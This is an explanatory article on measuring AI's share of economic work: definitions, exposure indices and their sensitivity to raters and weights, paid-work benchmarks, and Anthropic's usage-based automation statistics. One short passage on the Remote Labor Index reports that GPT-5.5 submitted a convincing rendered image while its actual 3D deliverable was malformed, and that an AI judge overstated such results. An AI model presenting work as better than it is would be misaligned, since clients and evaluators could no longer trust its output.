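# Measuring how much of a national economy AI has automated

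## What the automated share of an economy means

The automated share of an economy is the fraction of its work that machines do instead of people. Economists have long used the idea to study looms, tractors, industrial robots and office software. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made it more urgent because they can do parts of many office jobs that earlier machines could not.

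No statistical office publishes a figure for how much of an economy AI has automated. Only partial measures exist: ratings of what AI could do, company records of what people ask it to do, surveys, and the older statistics on output, incomes and jobs. Their results differ widely, and much of the gap comes from differences in definitions rather than data. These differences matter a good deal if a government wants to tie a tax or a benefit to the figure, or if countries want to write it into an agreement.

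### Production as a set of tasks

Most research on automation rests on the task model. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) illustrates it with the production of a shirt, which involves designing the shirt, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts, and shipping and selling the result. Each task is done by either labor or capital, which here includes software as well as machinery. Automation moves a task from labor to capital. In growth models of this kind, the fraction of all tasks that capital does is often written as β, and it is the nearest thing in economic theory to an "automated share".

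In the model, a firm automates a task only when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker, so automation depends on wages as well as on what machines can do. The same software may pay for itself in a high-wage country but not in a low-wage one. The savings can also be small. *Automation*, a review of the field (Restrepo, 2023), describes "so-so" technologies, which take tasks from workers while barely lowering costs.

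Machines also get better at tasks they already do. A faster computer running the same payroll makes the economy more productive but does not change β.

### From exposure to displacement

People in this field often use five words interchangeably, and customer service representatives are a good occupation for showing how they differ. Most measures of AI's reach into work use task lists from the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It holds detailed profiles of 923 occupations, including the tasks in each.

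O*NET OnLine lists thirteen tasks for customer service representatives, including talking with customers by telephone or in person, keeping records of each interaction, working out charges, settling billing complaints and selling additional services. About 2.8 million Americans held the job in 2024, and median pay in 2025 was $44,770.

*Exposure* is a judgment that AI could do a task, or greatly speed it up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. For example, the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, estimated that 86 percent of customer service tasks had high automation potential (cited in Rogelberg 2026, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). But del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in their literature review *AI and jobs*, point out that exposure measures assess only feasibility and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that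 determine whether and how fast firms adopt the technology.

*Adoption* is any use of AI by a firm or worker, regardless of how much they use it. A call center has adopted AI whether its staff use a chatbot to tidy up one email a week or AI answers half its calls.

*Augmentation* is the use of AI to help a person who still does the task. Rogelberg describes a 2023 study, led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, of more than 5,000 customer support agents. An AI assistant raised the agents' hourly productivity by an average of 14 percent while they continued to talk to customers.

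*Automation* is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine, as when software handles a billing complaint from the first message to the refund. Whether a change counts as automation or augmentation depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. For example, AI might draft the record of a call and the representative might correct it. If "draft the note" and "check the note" are two tasks, AI has automated one of them. If "keep records of customer interactions" is a single task, as it is in the official profile, the representative still does it with AI's help.

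Tasks also come in sequences, which makes it even harder to treat each one separately. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps that people do by hand or with AI, or that AI does alone in an unbroken run. In this model, the usual rule that each step goes to whoever has the comparative advantage in it can fail. AI may do a step in the middle of a run because it also does the steps before and after it.

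*Displacement* is the loss of jobs, hours or pay by workers whose tasks machines have taken over. (Acemoglu and Restrepo use "displacement effect" more narrowly, for the loss of the task itself.) Automation need not cause displacement. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives radiologists as the standard case. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised against training any more radiologists, but their number and pay have since risen. Reading scans is only part of the job, and when a machine speeds up one part, the others can become more valuable.

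The evidence on whether AI is displacing customer service workers is mixed. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service roles. US employment of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to government figures in the Daily Herald. Yet Rogelberg reports that call center employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 through 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. Some of the American jobs may have moved abroad. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, takes the Philippine figures as a sign that AI makes calls cheaper and companies therefore buy more of them. That is possible, but the growth began long before the current AI systems, and nobody knows how many Filipinos the industry would employ without them. The difficulty of showing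 that AI, rather than something else, caused a change in the data is called the problem of attribution, and it affects every statistic on jobs, output or income.

### A hundred hours of work

A hypothetical office whose staff work 100 hours a week illustrates the differences. AI could speed up tasks that take 40 of those hours, and the staff use it for tasks that take 15. AI fully takes over the tasks that took 5 of those 15 hours. A person still does the other 10 hours of work but now finishes in 7, saving 3. That saves 8 hours in total, but new tasks, such as reviewing what the AI has written, take up 6 of them, so the staff end up working 98 hours.

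| What one counts | Share of the original 100 hours |
|---|---|
| Exposure: work that AI could speed up | 40 percent |
| Adoption: work in which people use AI | 15 percent |
| Labor saved, through automation and augmentation together | 8 percent |
| Automation: whole tasks that AI has taken over | 5 percent |
| Net fall in hours worked, after new tasks | 2 percent |

Someone could call any of these figures "the share of work that AI has automated", yet the highest is twenty times the lowest. Only the 5 percent figure fits the definition of automation above. Displacement is at most 2 percent, and might be zero if the staff work slightly shorter days for the same pay. If cheaper service attracted enough new customers, hours would rise above 100 while the automated share stayed at 5 percent.

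Other weightings give different results. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes a measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if AI could in theory speed it up and Claude's usage data include enough work-related use of it. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. If all 15 hours passed the threshold, the office would score 10 percent, with 5 points from the automated hours and 5 from the 10 augmented hours at half weight. The half weight is a convention and doesn't measure the time augmentation saved, which was 30 percent in this office.

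Real figures differ in the same way. About 36 percent of Americans used generative AI at the end of 2025, according to one estimate in The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, but only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day. The share of work hours that involved it rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. This share corresponds to the 15 in the example. It measures adoption, so the automated part of it must be smaller.

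### Tasks, hours, wages or value added

The office example measures automation in hours and changes the definition, but the automated share also depends on the unit of measurement. Take a firm with three customer service representatives and a manager who earns three times as much as each of them, all working the same hours. Software takes over the record-keeping, which used to fill a quarter of each representative's week. Record-keeping is one of the thirteen tasks on the official list for the occupation, or 8 percent. It is 25 percent of the representatives' hours and 19 percent of the firm's. It is only 12.5 percent of the wage bill, because the manager's higher-paid hours have not changed. If the firm pays 1 percent of its value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) to use the software, the software's share of production measured by that payment is 1 percent.

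Measuring AI's share of the economy by value added can mislead, because successful automation can shrink that share. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that the share of US private-business income going to computers rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The share fell even though firms use far more computing than they did in 1999, because computing became so much cheaper.

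Dollar figures also measure the size of the AI industry better than they measure automation. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that US spending on computing for AI reached $219 billion in 2025, up from $37 billion in 2023. Spending grew by 142 percent in 2025, but after adjusting for falling prices and better models, they find that AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. They propose an "AI GDP" to track the whole sector, because national accounts scatter it across cloud computing, software publishing and dozens of other categories. This account would be useful, but it would not show how many tasks people had stopped doing.

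For that purpose, hours are probably the least bad unit. An automated task takes up no working hours, so we have to count the hours people spent on it in a base year. The base year leaves open how to count tasks that appear later. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks for people enter the economy as machines take over old ones, so the automated share can stay flat or fall. They cite evidence that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed, so tilling the soil is one task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox and plow or with a satellite-guided tractor. They also assume that a task never goes back from machines to people, so β can only rise. Two economists could therefore measure different rates of automation over the same century.

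Task lists change slowly. The current release of O*NET has 18,838 task statements and 338 "emerging" ones, which are new or revised statements proposed for future data collection. A measure that uses such a list will record the tasks AI automates sooner than the tasks it creates.

### Separating AI from older machines

Much of the economy was automated before chatbots existed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950, and that they have taken over a little under 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year since. To get these figures, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each sector and label them decade by decade, a step they call heroic, so the exact values deserve little weight. Whatever the exact values, β would have kept rising in the 2020s without AI, so a measure of AI automation should count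 only the part of the rise that AI caused.

The automated share also depends on the base used to calculate it. The 100 hours in the example are hours that people work, so they exclude work that telephone exchanges and payroll programs took over earlier. If machines were doing half of all tasks before AI arrived, and the tasks were of equal size, AI's 5 percent of human hours would be 2.5 percent of all tasks.

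In call centers, it is easy to confuse new automation with old. The official profile of customer service representatives lists among their tools an interactive voice response system, the recorded menu that callers use by pressing or saying a number. When a company replaces this menu with a language model, it uses more AI, but no task has passed from a person to a machine for the calls the menu already handled. If the model also settles complaints that once went to a representative, those complaints do count as newly automated. A company's total of "calls handled by AI" would include both kinds of calls.

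Official statistics will only partly separate AI from other software. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, is a guidance note on this problem for the update of the international rules on GDP. According to an IMF presentation, the updated rules make AI an "of which" item within computer software. Countries that compile this item will be able to see how much they invest in AI, but not which tasks the software took over or whether a person or an older program did those tasks before.

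### The order of the instruments

The available measures apply to different stages between AI gaining a new capability and the economy changing. Task ratings can be made first, because they need only a list of tasks and a judgment about what AI could do. Usage records and surveys come later and show what people and firms do with AI.

Changes in the economy show up last, in productivity, income and employment statistics. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth in output that isn't explained by growth in labor and capital. It averaged 1.2 percent a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti, and AI should raise it if firms get more from the same workers and machines. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers, including an estimate for the self-employed. It averaged about 65 percent in the same sector over the same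 years. Automation lowers the labor share and new tasks for people raise it, so it can stay steady even when there is a lot of both. Employment records show whether workers have lost jobs, but they seldom give the reason.

Chopra (2026), in *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up*, argues for relying on the early measures in this sequence, since work changes inside a job long before the job disappears. He found that state GDP, income per head and unemployment each explain only about 5 percent of the variation between US states in a broad index of exposure, and he takes this as a failure of measurement. It could equally mean that exposure has not yet done much to those economies. Ratings of what AI could do are available early because they don't depend on anything having happened yet. Finding out whether anything has happened requires usage records, and then economic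 statistics.

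## Indices of which tasks AI could do

Researchers build an exposure index from a list of the tasks in each occupation, nearly always O\*NET's. People or language models rate each task for how much AI could speed it up. The researchers then weight the tasks within an occupation, ideally by the time workers spend on them, and add up the weighted ratings to get an exposure score between 0 and 1. They combine these scores with employment figures to get a national number, such as how many Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5.

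These indices are easy to calculate, but the ratings behind them are opinions about what AI could do, and O\*NET doesn't record how long any task takes.

### Earlier indices

This method predates chatbots. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne labeled some US occupations by their potential for automation, then used a machine-learning classifier to estimate it for the rest. They concluded in 2017 that up to 47 percent of US jobs were at risk. Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues (2024) call this result seminal in *Towards the Terminator Economy*. Melanie Arntz and colleagues modeled automation for individual tasks and then combined the results by occupation, which accounts for jobs that a machine can do only in part.

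Later indices dealt with AI specifically. Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with descriptions of workers' tasks. Edward Felten and colleagues linked what AI can do to the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that they standardized their scores so that the average occupation gets 0. Standardized scores can rank occupations but don't measure what share of work is exposed.

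### The 2023 ratings

Most current work relies on ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they produced the ratings. For each task, they asked whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a worker needs by at least half without lowering quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. The answers fall into four classes.

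| Class | Meaning | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI cannot halve the time at equal quality | 0 |
| E1 | A language model alone can halve the time | 1 |
| E2 | Only additional software built on the model could halve it | δ |
| E3 | Only a system that also handles images could halve it | δ |

The weight δ is the credit a task gets for a speed-up that depends on something more than the model. Eloundou and colleagues usually set it at one half. (They call the resulting score β, which has no connection with the β that stands for the automated share in growth models.)

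Suppose a worker spends 40 percent of the week on E1 tasks, 40 percent on E2 tasks and 20 percent on E0 tasks. With δ at one half, the occupation scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It scores 0.4 if δ is 0 and 0.8 if δ is 1. A count of occupations scoring above 0.5 would therefore include this one if δ is one half or 1 but not if δ is 0, even though the task ratings are the same.

The best-known results, from Eloundou and colleagues, use the middle value. About 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with more than half exposed. The 19 percent figure fell to 3 percent when they counted only what a language model could do alone, and rose to as much as 49 percent when they counted additional software in full. Scores differ widely by type of work. Frank and Javadian Sabet (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated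 before ChatGPT*, average the 2023 scores by occupational group and get 0.07 for construction and extraction and 0.74 for computer and mathematical jobs.

People experienced in judging OpenAI's models rated the tasks, and so did GPT-4. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the people came from a narrow range of occupations and mostly didn't know which job an activity belonged to. People and GPT-4 put a task in the same class 65.6 percent of the time. They agreed 80.8 percent of the time on whether a task was E1, but each marked only about 15 percent of tasks as E1, and two raters who picked their 15 percent at random would agree on about 75 percent of all tasks. The correlation between their E1 ratings was only 0.22.

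Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy studies keep using these ratings, while newer methods are used mostly by researchers. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, still uses GPT-4's 2023 ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models.

### The same tasks, rated by seven newer models

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rebuilt an exposure index to test how much of its result comes from AI and how much from the way researchers built the index. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O\*NET. The MIT team kept the four classes and the requirement that AI halve the time a task takes, but updated the assumed AI system to an agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and work in ordinary office software through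 the worker's own account. The agent has no custom connection to a company's internal systems.

They varied two features of the index, the first of which was the context given to each model. In one run, they provided only descriptions of the occupation and the task. In the other, they added up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, plus survey data on the occupation, such as how often workers have face-to-face discussions. They also instructed the model in this run to split the task into subtasks and base its rating on whatever takes up most of the time.

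The second was calibration. An uncalibrated score is the plain average of the seven models' ratings, while a calibrated score weights the models differently so that the result is as close as possible to Anthropic's observed exposure, which draws on records of Claude's use.

| Version of the index (δ = ½) | Mean task score | US workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 benchmark (GPT-4's ratings) | 0.348 | 36.2 million (27.7 percent) |
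| No context, uncalibrated | 0.465 | 69.0 million (52.8 percent) |
| No context, calibrated | 0.377 | 49.9 million (38.2 percent) |
| Context, uncalibrated | 0.311 | 39.0 million (29.9 percent) |
| Context, calibrated | 0.257 | 30.1 million (23.0 percent) |

All five counts use employment in May 2021. The benchmark's 27.7 percent is higher than the original 19 percent, probably because Mouchel and colleagues use GPT-4's ratings, while Eloundou and colleagues treated the human ratings as primary. The counts in the bottom four rows come from the same seven models and the same tasks, but the largest of them is more than twice the smallest.

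Context made the biggest difference, removing 30 million workers from the uncalibrated count, but whether it improved the ratings is less clear. Mouchel and colleagues checked how often a score ranks a task that people use Claude for above one that they don't, where guessing would be right half the time. The benchmark was right 77 percent of the time and the four new versions 79 to 82 percent, with the two no-context versions scoring highest. However, context raised the correlation between scores for whole occupations and observed exposure from 0.60 to 0.66 before calibration.

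This test favors the benchmark because Anthropic's measure gives zero to any task that the 2023 ratings put in E0. When Mouchel and colleagues looked only at tasks the benchmark rated as exposed, the benchmark did little better than guessing (54 percent), while the new versions reached 64 to 67 percent. The new versions were also better at separating physical from non-physical tasks, a test that doesn't use Anthropic's data.

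Calibration biases the index toward low ratings. Only 7.6 percent of the tasks show any recorded Claude use, so the closest fit comes from favoring whichever model gives the lowest ratings. Qwen3, the lowest rater, received just over half of the weight, and two models received none. Calibration also makes the index reflect what Claude's users do, which is mostly office work. In the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7 percent under the benchmark to 0.5 percent under the calibrated index with context, while in the highest-paid fifth it rises from 34.2 to 38.4 percent. A retraining program that used the calibrated scores would send more of its money to well-paid people. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do.

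### Credit for software that does not exist yet

With context, six of the seven new models rated more tasks as E1 than the 13.5 percent in the GPT-4 benchmark. But the new ratings put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in E2 and E3 together, compared with 41.4 percent in the benchmark. How the new ratings compare with the benchmark overall therefore depends on the value of δ.

| δ | 2023 benchmark | Context, uncalibrated | Context, calibrated |
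|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

*US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, from Mouchel and colleagues.*

Under the benchmark, the share of workers counted as exposed rises from about 4 percent to about 57 percent as δ goes from 0 to 1. The share under the calibrated index is higher than the benchmark's when δ is low and lower when δ is one half or more. Someone could therefore use the same ratings to report that AI exposure was either lower or higher than people had thought.

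Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the value of δ, and I think there is a stronger argument for this than the table alone.

Evidence can show that a task belongs in a different class. For example, an E2 task becomes E1 if somebody builds the missing software. But the right value of δ, the credit for tasks whose software is still missing, depends on what the index is for. An official who wants to know whom AI could affect this year should set δ near 0, while one planning for the next twenty years might set it near 1.

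Two ways of estimating δ would each change what is being measured. One is to check how the benchmark's E2 tasks are classified now. The calibrated index with context puts 18 percent of them in E1 and 41 percent in E0, which might suggest that a δ of one half was too high. But δ would then be the chance that the software arrives within about three years, and somebody would still have to choose the number of years. The other is to pick the value that best matches Claude's recorded use. Of the five values in the table, that is 0.5 for the benchmark, 0.25 for the calibrated index and 0 for the uncalibrated one. The result would then measure what people do with AI instead of what AI could do.

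Market research analysts score 0.50 under the benchmark and 0.89 under the calibrated index. One of their tasks, gathering data on competitors and analyzing their prices and sales, moved from E2 in GPT-4's 2023 ratings to E1 in the new models' ratings, because the agent specified in their instructions can search the web and fill in a spreadsheet by itself.

The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and δ cannot explain that. An occupation can reach 0.96 only if at least 92 percent of its weighted tasks are in E1, so the benchmark would score it at 0.92 or more whatever the value of δ. The raters classified the tasks differently, probably because the 2026 instructions put a task in E0 when most of it depends on being present in real time. The new score isn't obviously better, since software has been able to transcribe speech for years.

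### Language models as raters

It is easy to ask a language model which tasks language models can do, but the answers can vary widely between models. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and colleagues, who gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, so one model might put national exposure at 20 percent and another at 72 percent. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work.

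Models agree more closely under other instructions. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models rated almost 18,000 tasks on a different scale, about reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Their average ratings were 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6 out of 100. The 2023 instructions may produce more disagreement because rating a task E2 involves imagining software that somebody could build, and models may differ in what they assume could be built.

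A single model's ratings can also vary with its settings. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, changed only the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's answers. More than 20 percent of the labels changed when the prompt contained no supporting evidence, but fewer than 1.6 percent changed when it included news and research passages. The passages made the ratings more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, and in a later test, the team found that context did little to improve the ranking of tasks.

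The field has no set of correct answers to check these labels against. Mouchel and colleagues asked people and larger models to choose between their labels and the benchmark's, but they do not treat the results as evidence because they had picked cases that favored their own index. They propose drawing disputed tasks at random and having people who have worked in those occupations label them. A more direct check would be to time workers on the same task with and without AI. The study of customer support agents described earlier comes close to this. Its 14 percent rise in hourly productivity means about 12 percent less time per case, far short of the 50 percent reduction that counts as exposure, although the assistant in that study is now old.

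### How long each task takes

A rating for each task is of little use unless we know how much of the job the task takes up. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O\*NET labels "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. Other researchers weight tasks by how important workers rate them, or by how often workers do them. Mouchel and colleagues use frequency, so a phone call and a data analysis count equally if both happen once a day.

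Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, tried to supply the missing durations. The time a worker spends on a task each day is how often the task comes up multiplied by how long it takes each time. O\*NET's surveys provide the frequency. To estimate the duration, the team asked a language model which task takes longer in every pair of tasks within an occupation, and ranked the tasks by its answers. They then solved for durations that fit the ranking as closely as possible and added up to a seven-hour day.

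The new weights changed some scores substantially. The exposed share of massage therapists' work fell from 44 percent under the core-and-supplemental weights to 16 percent, because exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, take up little of their time. For actuaries the share rose from 37 to 89 percent, because a few exposed tasks, such as analyzing statistics and calculating premiums, fill most of their day. Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped off the list. Nine of those, including customer service representatives, were clerical or customer service jobs, while several of the occupations that replaced them were analytical, such as economists and statisticians.

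These weights are still estimates. The team had to drop parts of the ranking for 64 percent of occupations because it could not satisfy all of it. It also compared its rankings of task length with those of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement ranged from 0.50 for customer service representatives to 0.66 for human resources managers, which is about how well a typical worker agreed with the group. This comparison checks only the order of the durations, and nobody timed actuaries at work to check the 89 percent figure.

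### Tests on paid work

Another approach is to give AI systems real work and see whether the results are good enough. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced an index of the same name, made up of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold the researchers their original brief, files and finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

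An AI agent gets the brief and files and does the whole project without help. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the human's. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, uses the majority vote of three evaluators and reports that they agree 94.4 percent of the time.

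The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, not far below the median freelancer's price, so some of the work it can do may not yet be worth automating.

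OpenAI's GDPval gave very different results from the Remote Labor Index, whose first results came out in the same month. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, took tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and found that the best models were "approaching industry experts" in the quality of their work. Much of the difference comes from what each test requires. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They conclude that even high scores would not mean that AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

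Newer models have done well on parts of real jobs. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that their successors also fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The tasks come from one small organization, and meeting two-thirds of the grading criteria does not mean finishing two-thirds of the work.

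An exposure score of 0.74 for computer jobs and an automation rate of 15.8 percent can both be right. A task counts as exposed if AI halves the time it takes a person, who remains in charge, while the Remote Labor Index requires AI to do an entire project alone. The index is therefore closer to measuring automation, but it covers only a narrow part of the economy. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work that evaluators couldn't easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The final set of projects covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

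### Rankings and levels

Exposure indices give an early warning and cover nearly every occupation, whereas human evaluators can judge only a few hundred projects. The indices are also cheap to update. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues spent $250 on the language-model rankings behind the new time weights.

Defenders of these indices can also point out that the rankings of occupations vary less than the scores. When δ is one half or more, the calibrated index and the 2023 benchmark rank occupations very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, even though their estimates of the number of exposed workers differ by millions. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compares ratings by nine language models with older indices and finds average rank correlations of about 0.75 with the 2023 ratings and 0.80 with Felten's index, which did not use a language model as a rater. The correlation with Webb's patent-based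 index is only 0.31, so not every method produces a similar ranking.

The Remote Labor Index team found the same difference between order and level when they tried to replace their human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order but overstated the success of the two newest ones it graded by a factor of two to three. For example, GPT-5.5 had submitted a convincing picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

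A stable ranking is enough to decide which occupations to study first, but not to estimate an automated share, which depends on the level of the index. The ranking also does not hold at every δ. The correlation between the calibrated index and the benchmark is 0.86 when δ is 0.25 but 0.54 when δ is 0. When δ is 0, the indices count only tasks that AI could speed up without further software, so they differ most on who is exposed to the AI that already exists.

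## Usage records held by AI companies

Every request to a commercial AI system leaves a record with the company that runs it. Researchers can sort these records by task to see what people ask AI to do, instead of asking raters what it could do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published such studies. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports published since early 2025, matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O\*NET.

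The records cover only the work that reaches an AI system. About 35 percent of conversations in Claude's chat product concern computer and mathematical tasks, but the records don't show how much programming people do without Claude. Shares of usage therefore don't measure shares of the economy. If people used Claude ten times as much for everything, these shares would stay the same.

### From a conversation to a statistic

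*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 million conversations from one week in August 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and another million records from the API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software. The API records come from a pool of customers who account for about half of API use. The researchers sampled conversations rather than people, so someone who opens thirty chats a day counts thirty times as much as someone who opens one.

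Anthropic built a tool called Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, that uses Claude to read conversations and group them by topic. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and their percentages. To protect privacy, the tool hides small groups. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, a task within a country needed at least 15 conversations from 5 accounts to appear, so the report omits rare uses.

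Claude also picks the O\*NET task that best fits the conversation. The employee's request might match settling billing complaints, a task listed for customer service representatives. The match identifies the kind of work but not the person's job, so the shop's owner would get the same label for the same request.

Finally, Claude sorts the conversation into one of five patterns.

| Pattern | What happens | Counted as |
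|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine the work together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks Claude for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

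A conversation counts as automation if an employee sends Claude's first reply, and as augmentation if the employee reworks it with Claude over six messages.

These labels describe the form of a conversation, not whether a machine has taken over a task from a person. A transcript rarely shows who did the task before or what happened to the answer afterward. A request to translate a menu counts as automation even if the user would otherwise have used an older program or gone without a translation.

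The results also depend on the question put to the model. Researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, whose results Anthropic published, asked what role people keep when they work with Claude. They found that people stayed in charge in almost three out of four conversations and mostly reworked Claude's output before using it. Some of those conversations would surely count as directive in the index, since a person can hand over a draft in one message and still decide what to do with it.

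The labels are hard to check because nobody can read most of the underlying conversations. To check a set of new measures in its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small number of transcripts that users had submitted with feedback. For API records, it used internal and synthetic examples. Anthropic is confident that the measures are directionally accurate but warns against treating any of them as exact.

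### The fall in API automation

The automation share is the index's best-known number, and it has moved a good deal.

| Data from | Claude.ai: automation | Claude.ai: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41 percent | 56 percent | not sampled |
| August 2025 | 49 percent | 47 percent | 77 percent |
| November 2025 | 45 percent | 52 percent | about 75 percent |
| February 2026 | no figure in main text | 53 percent | "decreased sharply" |

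*Some conversations fit neither group. The 53 percent is from PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, and the other entries are from Anthropic's reports.*

Part of the change in Claude.ai's automation share may come from the model that labels the conversations. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for the August data. When they ran the same conversations through the older Sonnet 3.7, the automation share was 45 percent instead of 49. That 4-point gap is as large as the fall between August and November, when Anthropic changed the classifier again, to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and memory encouraged people to work more collaboratively. That may be true, but a change of classifier could also produce a fall of this size.

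The API figure is more important for measuring automation because businesses use the API to run Claude inside their own systems, often with nobody watching each exchange. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) mentions the sharp fall in one sentence of the main text, without giving a figure or a cause. PPC Land attributes the fall to "a shift in how workflows are classified", but this is its own interpretation.

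There is good reason to doubt Anthropic's method of counting, because it labels each API call as a separate task. By February, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, made up a large share of the API sample, and it splits a job into many small calls. Each API record contains only one prompt and its response, with no link to earlier exchanges. A developer might type one instruction, "fix this bug", and leave the agent to make twenty calls. The session as a whole is clearly directive, but a call that explains a file may look like learning, and one that checks some code may look like validation.

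A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the classifier labels 75 percent of ordinary API calls and 40 percent of Claude Code calls as automation. If Claude Code grows from 10 to 50 percent of the sample, the overall automation share falls from 71.5 to 57.5 percent, even though nobody has taken a task back from Claude. The only change in behavior is that more people are using a coding agent, which does not mean they are delegating less.

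What Anthropic has published about behavior mostly points toward more delegation. Two kinds of API workflow at least doubled their share between November and February: sales outreach, such as researching leads and drafting cold emails, and automated trading. In the newest release, from June 2026, Anthropic measured how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chats and sessions in Cowork, its agent for office work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, against a single human prompt in Claude Code. (This scale measures something slightly different from automation. Translating a paragraph is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide.)

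The fall was therefore probably caused more by the growing number of small coding calls than by businesses taking work back from Claude. Anthropic's published explanation doesn't show how many percentage points each accounts for. To find out, Anthropic could report the automation share with Claude Code separated out, label whole sessions instead of single calls, and run one classifier over both samples, as Appel and colleagues did for Claude.ai.

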